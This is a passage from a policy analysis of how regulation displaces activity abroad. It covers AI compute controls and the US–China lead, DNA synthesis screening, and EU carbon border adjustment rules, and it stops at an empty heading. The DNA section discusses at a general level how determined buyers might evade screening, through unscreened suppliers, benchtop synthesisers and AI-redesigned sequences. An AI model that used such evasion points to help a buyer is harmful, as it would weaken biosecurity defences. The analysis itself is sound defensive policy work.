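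Evidence from US states is thin. More than 300 business leaders in Colorado have argued that regulation, including the state's 2024 AI law, is pushing companies to leave, according to PYMNTS, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. A chamber of commerce there linked lost jobs to 98 companies that had relocated or chosen another site. The count does not show how many would have done so anyway, and the chamber's members have an interest in lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed mostly match existing industry practice. If developers stay under such laws, that is little evidence of what they would do under strict ones. Carbon research has the same problem, because governments gave free allowances to the industries most likely to leave.

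Computing power has also tended to gather where it already was. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveyed 187 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) belonging to six large providers in October 2023. Eight of the nine regions that offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training, were in the United States. One explanation in the paper is that early demand came from American developers, and economies of scale then made it cheaper to add chips in the same places. The survey counted regions rather than chips and left out private clusters and Google's own processors, so it is best used as evidence of how concentrated the business was before the recent building boom.

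Access to electricity can keep a firm in a country or give it a reason to leave. Schmid and colleagues think getting enough electricity soon matters more to AI companies than its price. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the United States connects new data centres to power faster than most countries, but that connections still take years in some regions. Several states are considering a halt to new data centres, and some counties have already imposed one. If a firm leaves because it can't get power, a compute control hasn't displaced it. But if the firm was already comparing sites abroad, a strict control could be the deciding factor.

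Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and capital. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes American agreements from May 2025 for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, one year's chips working together could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over two days. In August 2026 Brookings was still writing about what would happen if the Gulf plans were realised, so an analyst should count finished clusters rather than announced ones.

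Overseas sites carry risks. Brookings lists the theft of chips and models, local laws that may force a company to hand over data, and the leverage a host government gains once the buildings are in place. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. These risks are greater for training, the activity that compute controls target, than for inference, because a training cluster concentrates so much value in a single building. But Brookings also describes training as far less tied to location, which makes it easier to move.

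Staff may be the strongest tie between AI developers and a country for now. A few hundred researchers can be harder to relocate than a rented cluster, although they can often direct a run in another country without moving. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will make companies less dependent on specialised workers, and that they will choose locations for their computing power, electricity prices and rules. If that prediction is right, the tie will weaken over time. Leicht (2026), in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, thinks that other democracies could attract concerned American developers with better conditions, and should act soon. He also dismisses the idea, popular among some Europeans, that Anthropic might simply relocate.

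### Whether slowing at home hands the lead to rivals

Much of the public argument about compute controls concerns rivals already abroad. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI so that companies and governments could deal with the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged the tension between slowing down and keeping America's lead, and that he proposed limiting the transfer of advanced chips to China.

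Opponents say that slowing down would give the lead away. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that President Trump told AI leaders "whoever wins AI, wins". Companies face the same problem with one another. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points to a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

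Leading Chinese figures have given the opponents some support. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and that rules should target systems that exceed their design limits, not progress in general. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* reports his remarks and Altman's statement that slowing down had hurt OpenAI competitively. NDTV cites a Nikkei count of 16 models that ten Chinese companies launched in September. The count is evidence that Chinese companies are busy, but it doesn't measure how good the models are or whether American restraint had any effect on them.

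These arguments combine displacement with the lead, which is the distance between the best American and the best foreign models. If American developers slow down by four months and Chinese developers continue as before, the lead shrinks by four months but displacement is zero. A government may care as much about the lead as about displacement.

Displacement could even be negative, meaning that a control in one country also slows developers elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. They may also benefit from stolen secrets and smuggled chips.

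ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI development. The first restricts what companies use, such as computing power or AI systems that automate research. This would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect the lead to disappear. The second lets companies keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. Chinese companies would then have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap in capability might stay the same or grow. But customers would be comparing the latest Chinese models with older American ones, and some might switch even though American companies had better unreleased models.

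This resembles the spread of clean technology, in which a carbon price at home lowers emissions abroad. The size of the effect is uncertain. Release delays would reduce distillation, but not espionage or the movement of ideas through papers and conversations. The estimate of 13 to 14 months is also for a scenario that nobody has observed, so its range should be wider than one month.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is computing power, which he puts at nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. More chips allow more experiments and more AI workers, and he expects the advantage to grow as AI takes over more of the research. He considers the objections that China might pool its computing power while American companies stay divided, that export controls might fail, and that the United States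 might lose its lead by accident.

The nine-to-one ratio can be used to estimate how much of their advantage American developers would lose by cutting their computing power. If capability rises by a similar amount with each doubling of computing power, the advantage can be measured in doublings, and nine to one is about 3.2. Cutting American computing power by a third would lower the ratio to six to one, or about 2.6 doublings, a loss of less than a fifth of the advantage.

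By the same arithmetic, the ratio overstates the lead. Egan reports that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a ninth of the computing power would need about 25 months to match today's best American model. ChinaTalk's estimate of the actual gap is about a quarter of that. The gap is smaller because several American companies split the American total and use much of it to serve customers, while Chinese companies learn from American models. The United States does lead in total chips, but a government can't count on all of that lead when it decides how long it can wait.

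On this evidence, a modest American slowdown would probably not give China the lead within a few months, though a long slowdown might let China take it. A six-month lead is also too short for much optimism about a multi-year ban on large training runs, unless China accepts a similar limit or cannot get the chips. Both ChinaTalk and Parrack rely heavily on China being unable to get the chips, which makes the American slowdown depend on a separate compute control.

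### New chip production abroad

Limits on chip supply work differently because the restricted buyers are already abroad. Apart from smuggling, rented chips and the price effects worked out earlier, displacement is new production by chipmakers in the restricted country, which gain customers and experience they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

Egan reports that China is investing close to $100 billion in its chip industry through a state fund, and warns that heavy restrictions may encourage a supply chain beyond American control. Even close allies of the United States have begun to call for alternatives to American computing power. Not all of the Chinese investment is displacement, because China founded the fund in 2014, before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. There is also good evidence that the restrictions hurt. Egan quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as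 saying that his company's problem was chip bans, not money.

A single displacement rate is misleading because new production starts small and then grows. Suppose export controls deny a country 1 million chips a year. In response, its factories make an extra 200,000 chips in the first year, each with 40% of the performance of a denied chip, and this extra output grows by half each year. Measured by computing power, the extra production replaces 8% of what the controls denied in the first year and about 40% in the fifth. An analyst who measured displacement after one year might correctly judge the controls a success for that year but would miss the later growth.

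Even the first-year figure could be misleading, because the country could train a model above California's threshold within the year while the controls denied it 92% of the computing power it wanted. Matching the earlier cluster of 10,000 chips, which finished a run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days, would take 25,000 of these domestic chips. The 200,000 extra chips would be enough for eight such clusters, if the country used them for training and could connect them well.

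## Estimating displacement from a DNA synthesis control

A laboratory that dislikes one DNA supplier's rules can order from another the same day, whereas a country that loses access to AI chips has to build factories before it can replace them. Ordinary customers have little reason to switch suppliers, but a buyer with bad intent has a strong one, so an analyst needs to estimate displacement separately for each group.

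### Who sells synthetic DNA

Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Up to five times as many make oligos, which are shorter pieces. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) cites an estimate that just five companies (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist Bioscience, IDT and Eurofins) earn 45% to 50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue.

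All five belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders and customers. It has 40 members from 10 countries, according to Diggans (2025) in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*. The consortium says its members represent about 80% of the world gene synthesis market, but it first gave that number in 2009, and RAND describes the figure as unverified.

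Even if the figure is right, it is a share of sales, so it doesn't mean that 80% of suppliers screen. If all 40 members made gene-length DNA, they would be only a fifth of the 200 companies. RAND also cites an inventory of 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries, which identifies 69 that screen and 16 that don't. Nobody has established whether most of the others screen. The share of sales helps predict how many ordinary orders would move, but a buyer who wants to avoid screening cares how many suppliers don't screen.

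### What screening costs an ordinary customer

Comparing a sequence with a database costs a supplier very little because free software can do it, but checking the customer costs more. The Institute for Progress cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. RAND assumes that a further check on a flagged order costs €100, which it considers conservative because some companies report about $20.

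On these figures, human review costs $1.40 per order if a customer places ten orders a year with one supplier. If one order in 100 raises a flag, the further checks add about $1 per order, averaged over all the supplier's orders. The total is roughly $2.50, or 1.8% of a $140 order, which is the midpoint of the $70 to $210 that the Institute for Progress gives as the typical price of a gene-length order. American air passengers pay a similar share of the average fare for airport security.

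Suppose customers in an adopting country place 1 million orders a year, 800,000 with domestic suppliers and 200,000 with foreign ones that do not screen. A new law makes domestic DNA 1.8% more expensive. With the Armington elasticity of 4 from the steel example, about 12,000 orders move abroad. DNA buyers can probably switch more easily than steel buyers, but even with an elasticity of 10, only about 30,000 orders move, less than 4% of the domestic total.

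Higher prices are probably the smaller part of the burden. RAND estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would bring €6 of benefits for every €1 of cost, and net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year. This implies costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year, close to the size of the EU's whole market for synthetic DNA ($0.8 billion to $1.1 billion). The market should grow over the ten years that RAND models, but a few dollars per order would still not add up to that much. RAND attributes most of the cost to compliance work by suppliers and research organisations and to possible delays in research.

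RAND nevertheless expects little research to leave the EU, because DNA is a small part of research budgets. It finds that the costs would exceed the benefits only if far more research stopped or relocated than it expects. These estimates rest on interviews and simplified assumptions about how laboratories respond, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what laboratories did.

The delays will also fall unevenly, because most orders clear automated screening but a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens may trigger manual review repeatedly. If its supplier charged it the full €100 each time, a $140 order would cost at least 70% more. The legitimate customers who place the most sensitive orders therefore have the strongest reason to leave. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes a similar risk in transport, where legitimate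 researchers deliberately get around the rules to avoid bureaucratic delays. The Institute for Progress suggests a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and then order from any supplier. This might prevent more displacement among pathogen laboratories than cheaper screening would.

### Buyers who want to avoid questions

RAND's model gives some idea of how much harm could move. In the model, accidents and deliberate attacks each account for roughly half of the risk. About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which could still order the material. Screening would prevent almost all accidents at other laboratories.

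RAND divides attackers into naive ones, who don't know about screening, and strategic ones, who look for ways around it. Only strategic attackers are likely to seek a supplier abroad. If the total risk is 100 points, accidents at approved laboratories account for 25, accidents elsewhere for 25, and attacks for 50. Suppose domestic screening stops everything except accidents at approved laboratories, which cuts the risk by 75 points, but nine in ten strategic attackers then get the DNA from another supplier.

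The result depends on how much of the attack risk comes from strategic attackers, which is unclear from RAND's published split. If they account for 10 of the 50 points, 9 points move and the harm-weighted rate is 12%. If they account for 40, the rate is 48%. Strategic attackers are probably more capable than naive ones, which is a reason to expect a rate towards the upper end. The earlier example gave a rate of 90% because it assumed every dangerous buyer was determined.

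The volume rate in the order example is between 1.5% and 4%. It counts orders that stay and go through screening as part of the cut at home, just as the leakage rate counts emissions that a steelmaker saves with better equipment. So a country could lose very few orders to foreign suppliers while a third or more of the harm it hoped to prevent moved elsewhere. Trade statistics would show only the lost orders. Evidence about the harm has to come from independent tests of suppliers, and the testers have kept several of these studies private to avoid revealing weaknesses.

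### Machines inside the laboratory

A customer with a benchtop synthesiser can stop ordering gene-length DNA without leaving the country. Neither order counts nor customs data would reveal the switch. The Institute for Progress says few laboratories have these machines today, but it expects them to become more common and to make longer sequences. Its *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* adds that new chemical methods and automation could make them much more capable and easier to obtain.

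Manufacturers can build screening into a machine, even one that never connects to the internet, and this is much easier at the design stage than modifying thousands of machines later. The new American policy requires built-in screening for machines that federally funded laboratories buy, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified. For older machines, 王 reports, the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks.

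Suppose laboratories own 1,000 machines without screening and retire 10% of the remaining ones each year, while manufacturers sell 2,000 new machines with screening over five years. The share without screening falls from 100% to 23%, but 590 of the old machines are still in use, and a dangerous user needs access to only one. If a buy-back scheme raised the retirement rate to 30% a year, 168 would remain. The number of unscreened machines, and who can use them, is a better measure of the risk than their share.

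Private laboratories could still buy new machines without screening if manufacturers made two versions. A single version would probably be cheaper to produce, so the federal rule may reach some private buyers too. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

### The rules at the end of 2026

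American policy has moved from advice to conditions on funding. Epstein and colleagues trace the first government guidance, a voluntary best practice, to 2010. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the next step, which required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and later tests found that some did not screen well enough. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

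The November 2026 policy adds enforcement. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, NIST will test the screening services and the suppliers, and the services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, will apply, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president could change the policy.

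Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders, not only federally funded ones, but the policy provides no way to enforce this. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, would go further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers. California is considering a bill of its own. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that already screens, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid.

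The EU's Biotech Act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council must both agree to it, which often takes more than a year. Companies that RAND interviewed did not know whom to contact in the EU about a suspicious order, although they had contacts in Britain and the United States.

Britain's guidance is voluntary, but its government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that a mandate would bring £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent. The government replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), that the Centre had been invited to present the study to officials and advisers.

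Chinese suppliers matter more than European ones because there are three times as many of them. The Institute for Progress says leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps toward screening, and some belong to the industry consortium. RAND's list of governments that have promoted good screening practice includes Britain, the United States and New Zealand, but not China. An analyst should therefore treat screening in China as voluntary unless a Chinese legal text shows otherwise.

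RAND compared the three kinds of rule for the EU, using a simulation with more than 200 uncertain inputs. It estimated net benefits of about €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from conditions on research funding, and €4.6 billion from a mandate. By this estimate, an American-style policy would bring about a quarter of the benefit of a mandate. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, which depend on guesses about very rare disasters. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, commissioned the study, and its staff also wrote *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*.

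### How much partial screening helps

The usual objection to partial screening is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel's staff reply that screening reduces risk not only when suppliers refuse orders, but also by deterring buyers who fear discovery and leaving records that investigators can use. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* likewise argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know an order can be traced to them.

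Their main example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped the police recover stolen cars. In American cities that introduced it, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. This supports the claim that hidden checks deter people, but it doesn't show that low coverage would work for DNA synthesis. A car thief steals repeatedly and takes the same risk each time, while someone planning an attack may need only one successful purchase. In Sentinel's own model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and protection improves quickly only above 50% to 60%.

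A simplified version of that model shows why. Suppose a buyer chooses suppliers at random. A share c of them screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e, so each attempt fails with probability r = c·e. After a refusal, the buyer is caught or gives up with probability s, and otherwise tries again. The chance P that the buyer eventually succeeds is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, continuing and succeeding later:

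P = (1 − r) + r·(1 − s)·P

Solving for P gives:

P = (1 − r) / (1 − r·(1 − s))

The table shows the result when screening catches 90% of dangerous orders. The figures are illustrative.

| Suppliers that screen | P if a refusal stops 10% of buyers | P if a refusal stops 50% of buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% |

Even universal screening leaves a determined buyer with a better than even chance of success if refusals rarely have consequences. If refusals have no consequences, s is zero and P is 100% in every row. Reporting suspicious orders to the police may therefore be as valuable as signing up more suppliers, and s is lower than it could be when companies don't know whom to call in the EU. P is also 100% if some suppliers don't screen and the buyer already knows which ones.

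Coverage here means the share of suppliers, not sales, so it depends on where the 200 companies are located. Binding rules in the United States and the EU would cover about 36% of them. To reach the 80% that Sentinel's staff recommend, more than two thirds of the remaining companies would have to screen voluntarily. If China also adopted a rule, the three rules would cover 69%, and only about a third of the rest would have to screen voluntarily. These estimates assume that every company with a legal duty complies and that a buyer is equally likely to try any supplier.

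There is some evidence that rules affect suppliers outside the countries that adopt them. One German supplier began using a better screening service because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. RAND estimates that wide adoption outside the EU would raise the net benefits of an EU mandate by about half. Foreign suppliers with no American customers would not face pressure from the grant rules. Duties on imported DNA might affect more of them, though border agents lack standard protocols for identifying suspect biological material.

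The American policy may also weaken deterrence by making it clearer which suppliers screen. Federally funded laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, but Sentinel's staff warn against public lists of companies that screen, because dangerous buyers could use them to avoid those companies. A list reveals less if many uncertified suppliers also screen, which is another reason for a rule that covers a whole country.

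Critics of partial screening have a stronger argument based on the technology's limits. Most systems look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack points out that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence to look less similar to them. Developers have patched the weaknesses researchers have reported, but new ones may appear. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because methods for assembling DNA from shorter pieces have improved. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall says that many ways of modifying DNA don't require ordering it.

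Supporters say that screening gives countries time to prepare vaccines and other defences. The delay would have to last years, since low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccines. One refused order might delay a determined buyer by only weeks. To cause a delay of years, screening would have to stop most such buyers or keep the less skilled ones from succeeding.

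The number of people with the skill is also changing. In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially help with the full set of laboratory tasks needed to make a virus, but participants with access to them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial, expects later models to help more. Monrad and colleagues still support screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if it became less robust.

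## Building a border adjustment, as the EU has done

A government that expects a control to push activity abroad can subsidise firms that stay, charge for imports, refund exporters, or combine these measures. Such measures have been used longest in climate policy. The EU protected its factories with free emissions allowances for two decades and is now replacing those allowances with a charge on imports. To collect that charge, it has had to gather data on foreign factories and set up several new institutions.

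### Four ways to protect producers

Free allocation requires no information about foreign mills. The EU calculates a plant's free allowances by multiplying its output by a benchmark, based on the average emissions per tonne of the 10% most efficient plants making the same product. Plants that emit more than the benchmark buy allowances for the excess. According to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*, a trade news summary of a Commission report, the sectors now under CBAM received about 54% of all free allowances between 2021 and 2025.

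How well free allowances prevent leakage depends on whether they rise and fall with a plant's output. Suppose the steel plant in the earlier example receives its 1.5 million allowances however much steel it makes. An extra tonne of steel costs it two allowances, or €160. The plant could cut output, sell the spare allowances and let a foreign mill take the orders. If it instead receives 1.5 allowances for each tonne it makes, an extra tonne costs two allowances and brings in 1.5, for a net cost of €40. Economists call this an output-based rebate. The EU's system falls between the two, because the authorities adjust a plant's allowances only when its output changes by more than 15%.

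The rebate keeps the mill competitive at home and abroad, and the mill still gains from cutting its emissions per tonne. But if steel costs only €40 more, builders have less reason to use less steel or choose a cleaner material. The government also gives up the revenue from auctioning the allowances.

An import charge lets the price of steel rise by the full carbon cost, because foreign mills face the cost too. If the charge depends on each mill's own emissions, it also gives foreign mills a reason to cut them, but the government then needs emissions data from factories outside its jurisdiction. The charge does not protect domestic steel sold abroad.

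An export rebate refunds the carbon cost when goods leave the country. Combined with an import charge, it shifts the carbon price from what a country makes to what it uses. If the refund equals the exporter's own carbon cost, a mill that cuts its emissions by 0.1 tonnes per tonne of exported steel saves €8 in allowances but loses €8 of refund. If the refund is instead set at the benchmark rate, the mill keeps whatever it saves.

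| Measure | Protects sales at home | Protects exports | Domestic buyers pay the carbon cost | Needs foreign emissions data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowances fixed in advance | Little | Little | Mostly | No |
| Allowances that follow output | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Import charge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Export rebate | No | Yes | No effect | No |

### Two proposals from research

*Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes an import tariff that needs no foreign emissions data. Its Leakage Border Adjustment Mechanism (LBAM) sets a tariff for each product just high enough to return imports to the level they would have reached without the EU's carbon price.

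In a hypothetical market, the EU buys 100 million tonnes of steel a year at €600 per tonne, 80 million from its own mills and 20 million from abroad. For each €10 rise in the price, buyers cut their purchases by 0.5 million tonnes, EU mills raise output by 2 million and foreign mills raise exports to the EU by 1 million. A carbon price then adds €100 to the cost of each tonne made in the EU.

| Policy | Steel price | EU output (million tonnes) | Imports (million tonnes) |
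|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon price | €600 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Carbon price alone | €657 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Carbon price and LBAM tariff of €80 | €680 | 76.0 | 20.0 |
| Carbon price and import charge of €100, if foreign mills are as clean as EU mills | €686 | 77.1 | 18.6 |
| Carbon price and import charge of €150, if foreign mills emit 50% more | €700 | 80.0 | 15.0 |

The LBAM tariff returns imports to 20 million tonnes. A charge on all the carbon in imported steel would reduce them further, so Campolmi and colleagues expect trading partners to object less to LBAM. A regulator can calculate the €80 tariff from the EU's own cost increase and how buyers and sellers respond to prices. The real formula uses four figures for each sector: the share of EU consumption that EU firms supply, how import demand and foreign supply each respond to price, and how energy use affects output.

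Campolmi and colleagues simulated a rise in the EU carbon price from $15 to $105 across 131 manufacturing sectors. World emissions fell by 0.85% without any border measure and by 0.87% with CBAM's present coverage. LBAM tariffs, which averaged only 1.3%, raised the cut to 0.97%, and adding export subsidies raised it to 1.28%. A carbon charge on every sector, with truthful reporting, cut emissions by 1.43%.

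The model behind these results holds the number of firms fixed, so it leaves out investment in new plants abroad, the form of leakage with the strongest support in studies of working carbon markets. LBAM also charges clean and dirty foreign mills the same rate, which gives neither a reason to cut emissions. It avoids the need to measure foreign emissions, but a regulator who misjudges how buyers respond to prices will set the wrong tariff.

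The adopters' cuts make fuel cheaper, so other countries burn more of it. Neither an import charge nor LBAM does much about this. In 2021 the economists Samuel Kortum and David Weisbach proposed a mix of taxes to address it. The adopting country taxes fossil fuel when producers extract it, at a rate equal to the harm from the carbon. It then charges a lower rate on imported fuel and on the carbon in imported goods, refunds that lower rate on exported fuel, and subsidises some exported goods.

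Suppose the extraction tax is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the border rate is €30. Domestic users then pay €30 more for fuel than the world price, because importers pay €30 and exporters can claim it back. Domestic producers pay €80 but recover €30 through the higher price, so they receive €50 less. The €30 that falls on users lowers the world price of fuel, and the €50 that falls on producers raises it. If the two effects roughly cancel, foreign drivers and power stations have no reason to burn more, and foreign producers have no reason to extract more.

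The best split depends on how strongly foreign supply and demand respond to prices. The proposal also suits a country that extracts a lot of fuel, such as the United States, much better than the EU, which imports most of its oil and gas.

### Who has to pay under CBAM

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) created CBAM and lists the covered goods by customs code. Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, an article in a Turkish business newspaper, reports that iron and steel make up 69% of the covered imports by weight, fertilisers 15%, cement 11% and aluminium 5%. For steel, CBAM counts emissions from the production process but not, for now, from generating the mill's electricity. Most finished products containing steel are outside the scheme, although the Commission has proposed adding about 180 of them from 2028.

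Goods are exempt from the charge if they come from a country that belongs to the EU ETS, or has fully linked its own system to it, and producers there actually pay the carbon price. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge themselves from January 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) also exempts small importers, defined as those who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement combined in a calendar year. The exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. An importer who exceeds 50 tonnes is liable for the full amount, not just the excess. The European Commission expects the rule to exempt about 90% of importers while keeping 99% of emissions in the scheme. Each year it must recalculate the threshold needed to keep 99% of emissions covered,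 and change the current threshold if the two differ by more than 15 tonnes.

Importers above the threshold need permission to import. They apply through an online registry to the authority in their member state, which checks their tax debts, customs record and finances. Importers based outside the EU must use a customs representative who holds the authorisation and takes on the importer's obligations. If an importer passes 50 tonnes without authorisation, customs officers are to stop its imports for the rest of the year or until it is authorised, and the authority can fine it for the emissions in everything it imported that year. Because many firms were likely to apply at once, anyone who applied by 31 March 2026 could keep importing while they waited for a decision.

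### Measuring emissions in another country

The importer declares either the producer's actual emissions or a default value. Calculating actual emissions required a new accounting method, because the EU ETS measures the emissions of a whole plant, while a customs charge needs a figure for each tonne of product. CBAM's method divides a plant's emissions among the goods it makes and adds the emissions from certain inputs. The figure for steel screws, for example, includes the emissions from making the steel wire.

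Default values differ by product and country. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, from the international emissions trading forum ICAP, reports that the Commission marks up default values by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Fertiliser defaults rise by only 1% a year. Without a mark-up, any mill with emissions above its national average would gain by using the default instead of its actual emissions.

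Relying on default values can be expensive. *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (Steven, 2025) describes a shipment of Indian hot-rolled coil (steel sheet in rolls) that cost about €430 per tonne delivered to Italy. It estimates that the CBAM charge would be about €270 per tonne under the default values.

Under the European Commission's rules, an independent, accredited verifier must check actual emissions figures. The verifier must visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that, and can do some of the remaining work remotely. Verifiers may be based outside the EU but need accreditation from a recognised European body. A foreign producer can register its plant with the Commission, have its emissions verified once and share the result with all its European customers, so importers don't each have to pay for an inspection.

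### Two deductions

EU producers still receive some free allowances, so charging importers for every tonne would put foreign producers at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) therefore deducts the free allowances that an EU producer would have received for the same goods. For a simple product, the deduction in tonnes of carbon dioxide is

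D = F × K × B × M

- F, the CBAM factor, is the share of free allocation that remains in that year
- K is a correction factor that applies if the free allowances due to all plants exceed the total available
- B is the benchmark, in tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product
- M is the weight of the imported goods, in tonnes

GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*, a consultancy's guide, gives F as 97.5% in 2026, 95% in 2027, 51.5% in 2030, 14% in 2033 and zero from 2034.

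The benchmark depends on how the producer made the steel. For hot-rolled coil, Fastmarkets' *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* gives 1.370 for steel from a blast furnace, 0.481 for steel from iron reduced with natural gas, and 0.072 for steel from melted scrap.

The Commission added a separate benchmark for gas-based steel because importers would otherwise have owed more for cleaner, scrap-based steel. Suppose gas-based steel emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne and scrap-based steel emits 0.3. With the blast furnace benchmark, the deduction for gas-based steel would exceed its emissions, so importers would owe nothing for it. They would still owe about €17 per tonne for scrap-based steel. With the separate benchmark, they owe about €40 per tonne for gas-based steel.

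The other deduction is for carbon prices already paid abroad, so that producers do not pay twice for the same emissions. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, as summarised by SteelOrbis, sets the terms. The payment must come from a mandatory tax or trading scheme that covers goods sold at home as well as exports. Importers can claim only what the producer paid after free allowances, exemptions and refunds. Otherwise a government could charge its exporters a carbon price, hand the money back, and still reduce their bill in Europe. Countries with recognised schemes include Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

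An independent certifier must confirm the payment, unless the importer uses a default carbon price published by the Commission. Importers who use default emissions can only use the default carbon price. If a foreign scheme accepts international carbon credits, those credits can count for at most 10% of the emissions reported under that scheme.

### Buying and surrendering certificates

Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The Commission sets the certificate price at the average EU ETS auction price for each quarter of 2026, and will switch to weekly averages in 2027. The price for the first quarter was €75.36, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* gives €75.28 for the second quarter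 and €82.32 for the third. The fourth-quarter price is due on 4 January 2027.

The price for a quarter comes out only after the quarter ends, so importers in 2026 signed contracts without knowing exactly what they would owe. They also faced political uncertainty, because the border charge rises and falls with the domestic carbon price. S&P Global reports that allowance prices fell sharply in early 2026 after several member states called for a weaker EU ETS.

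SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* gives the dates for the first cycle. Certificate sales open on 1 February 2027. By 30 September 2027, importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender certificates for them. Guides written before the October 2025 reform give the old deadline of May 2027. Importers who bought too many certificates can ask the authorities to buy back the surplus by 31 October, and the Commission cancels any that remain on 1 November.

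From 2027, importers must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least 50% of the emissions in their imports so far that year, down from 80% in the original law. This is meant to keep them from leaving the whole bill until the following September.

### A shipment of 1,000 tonnes

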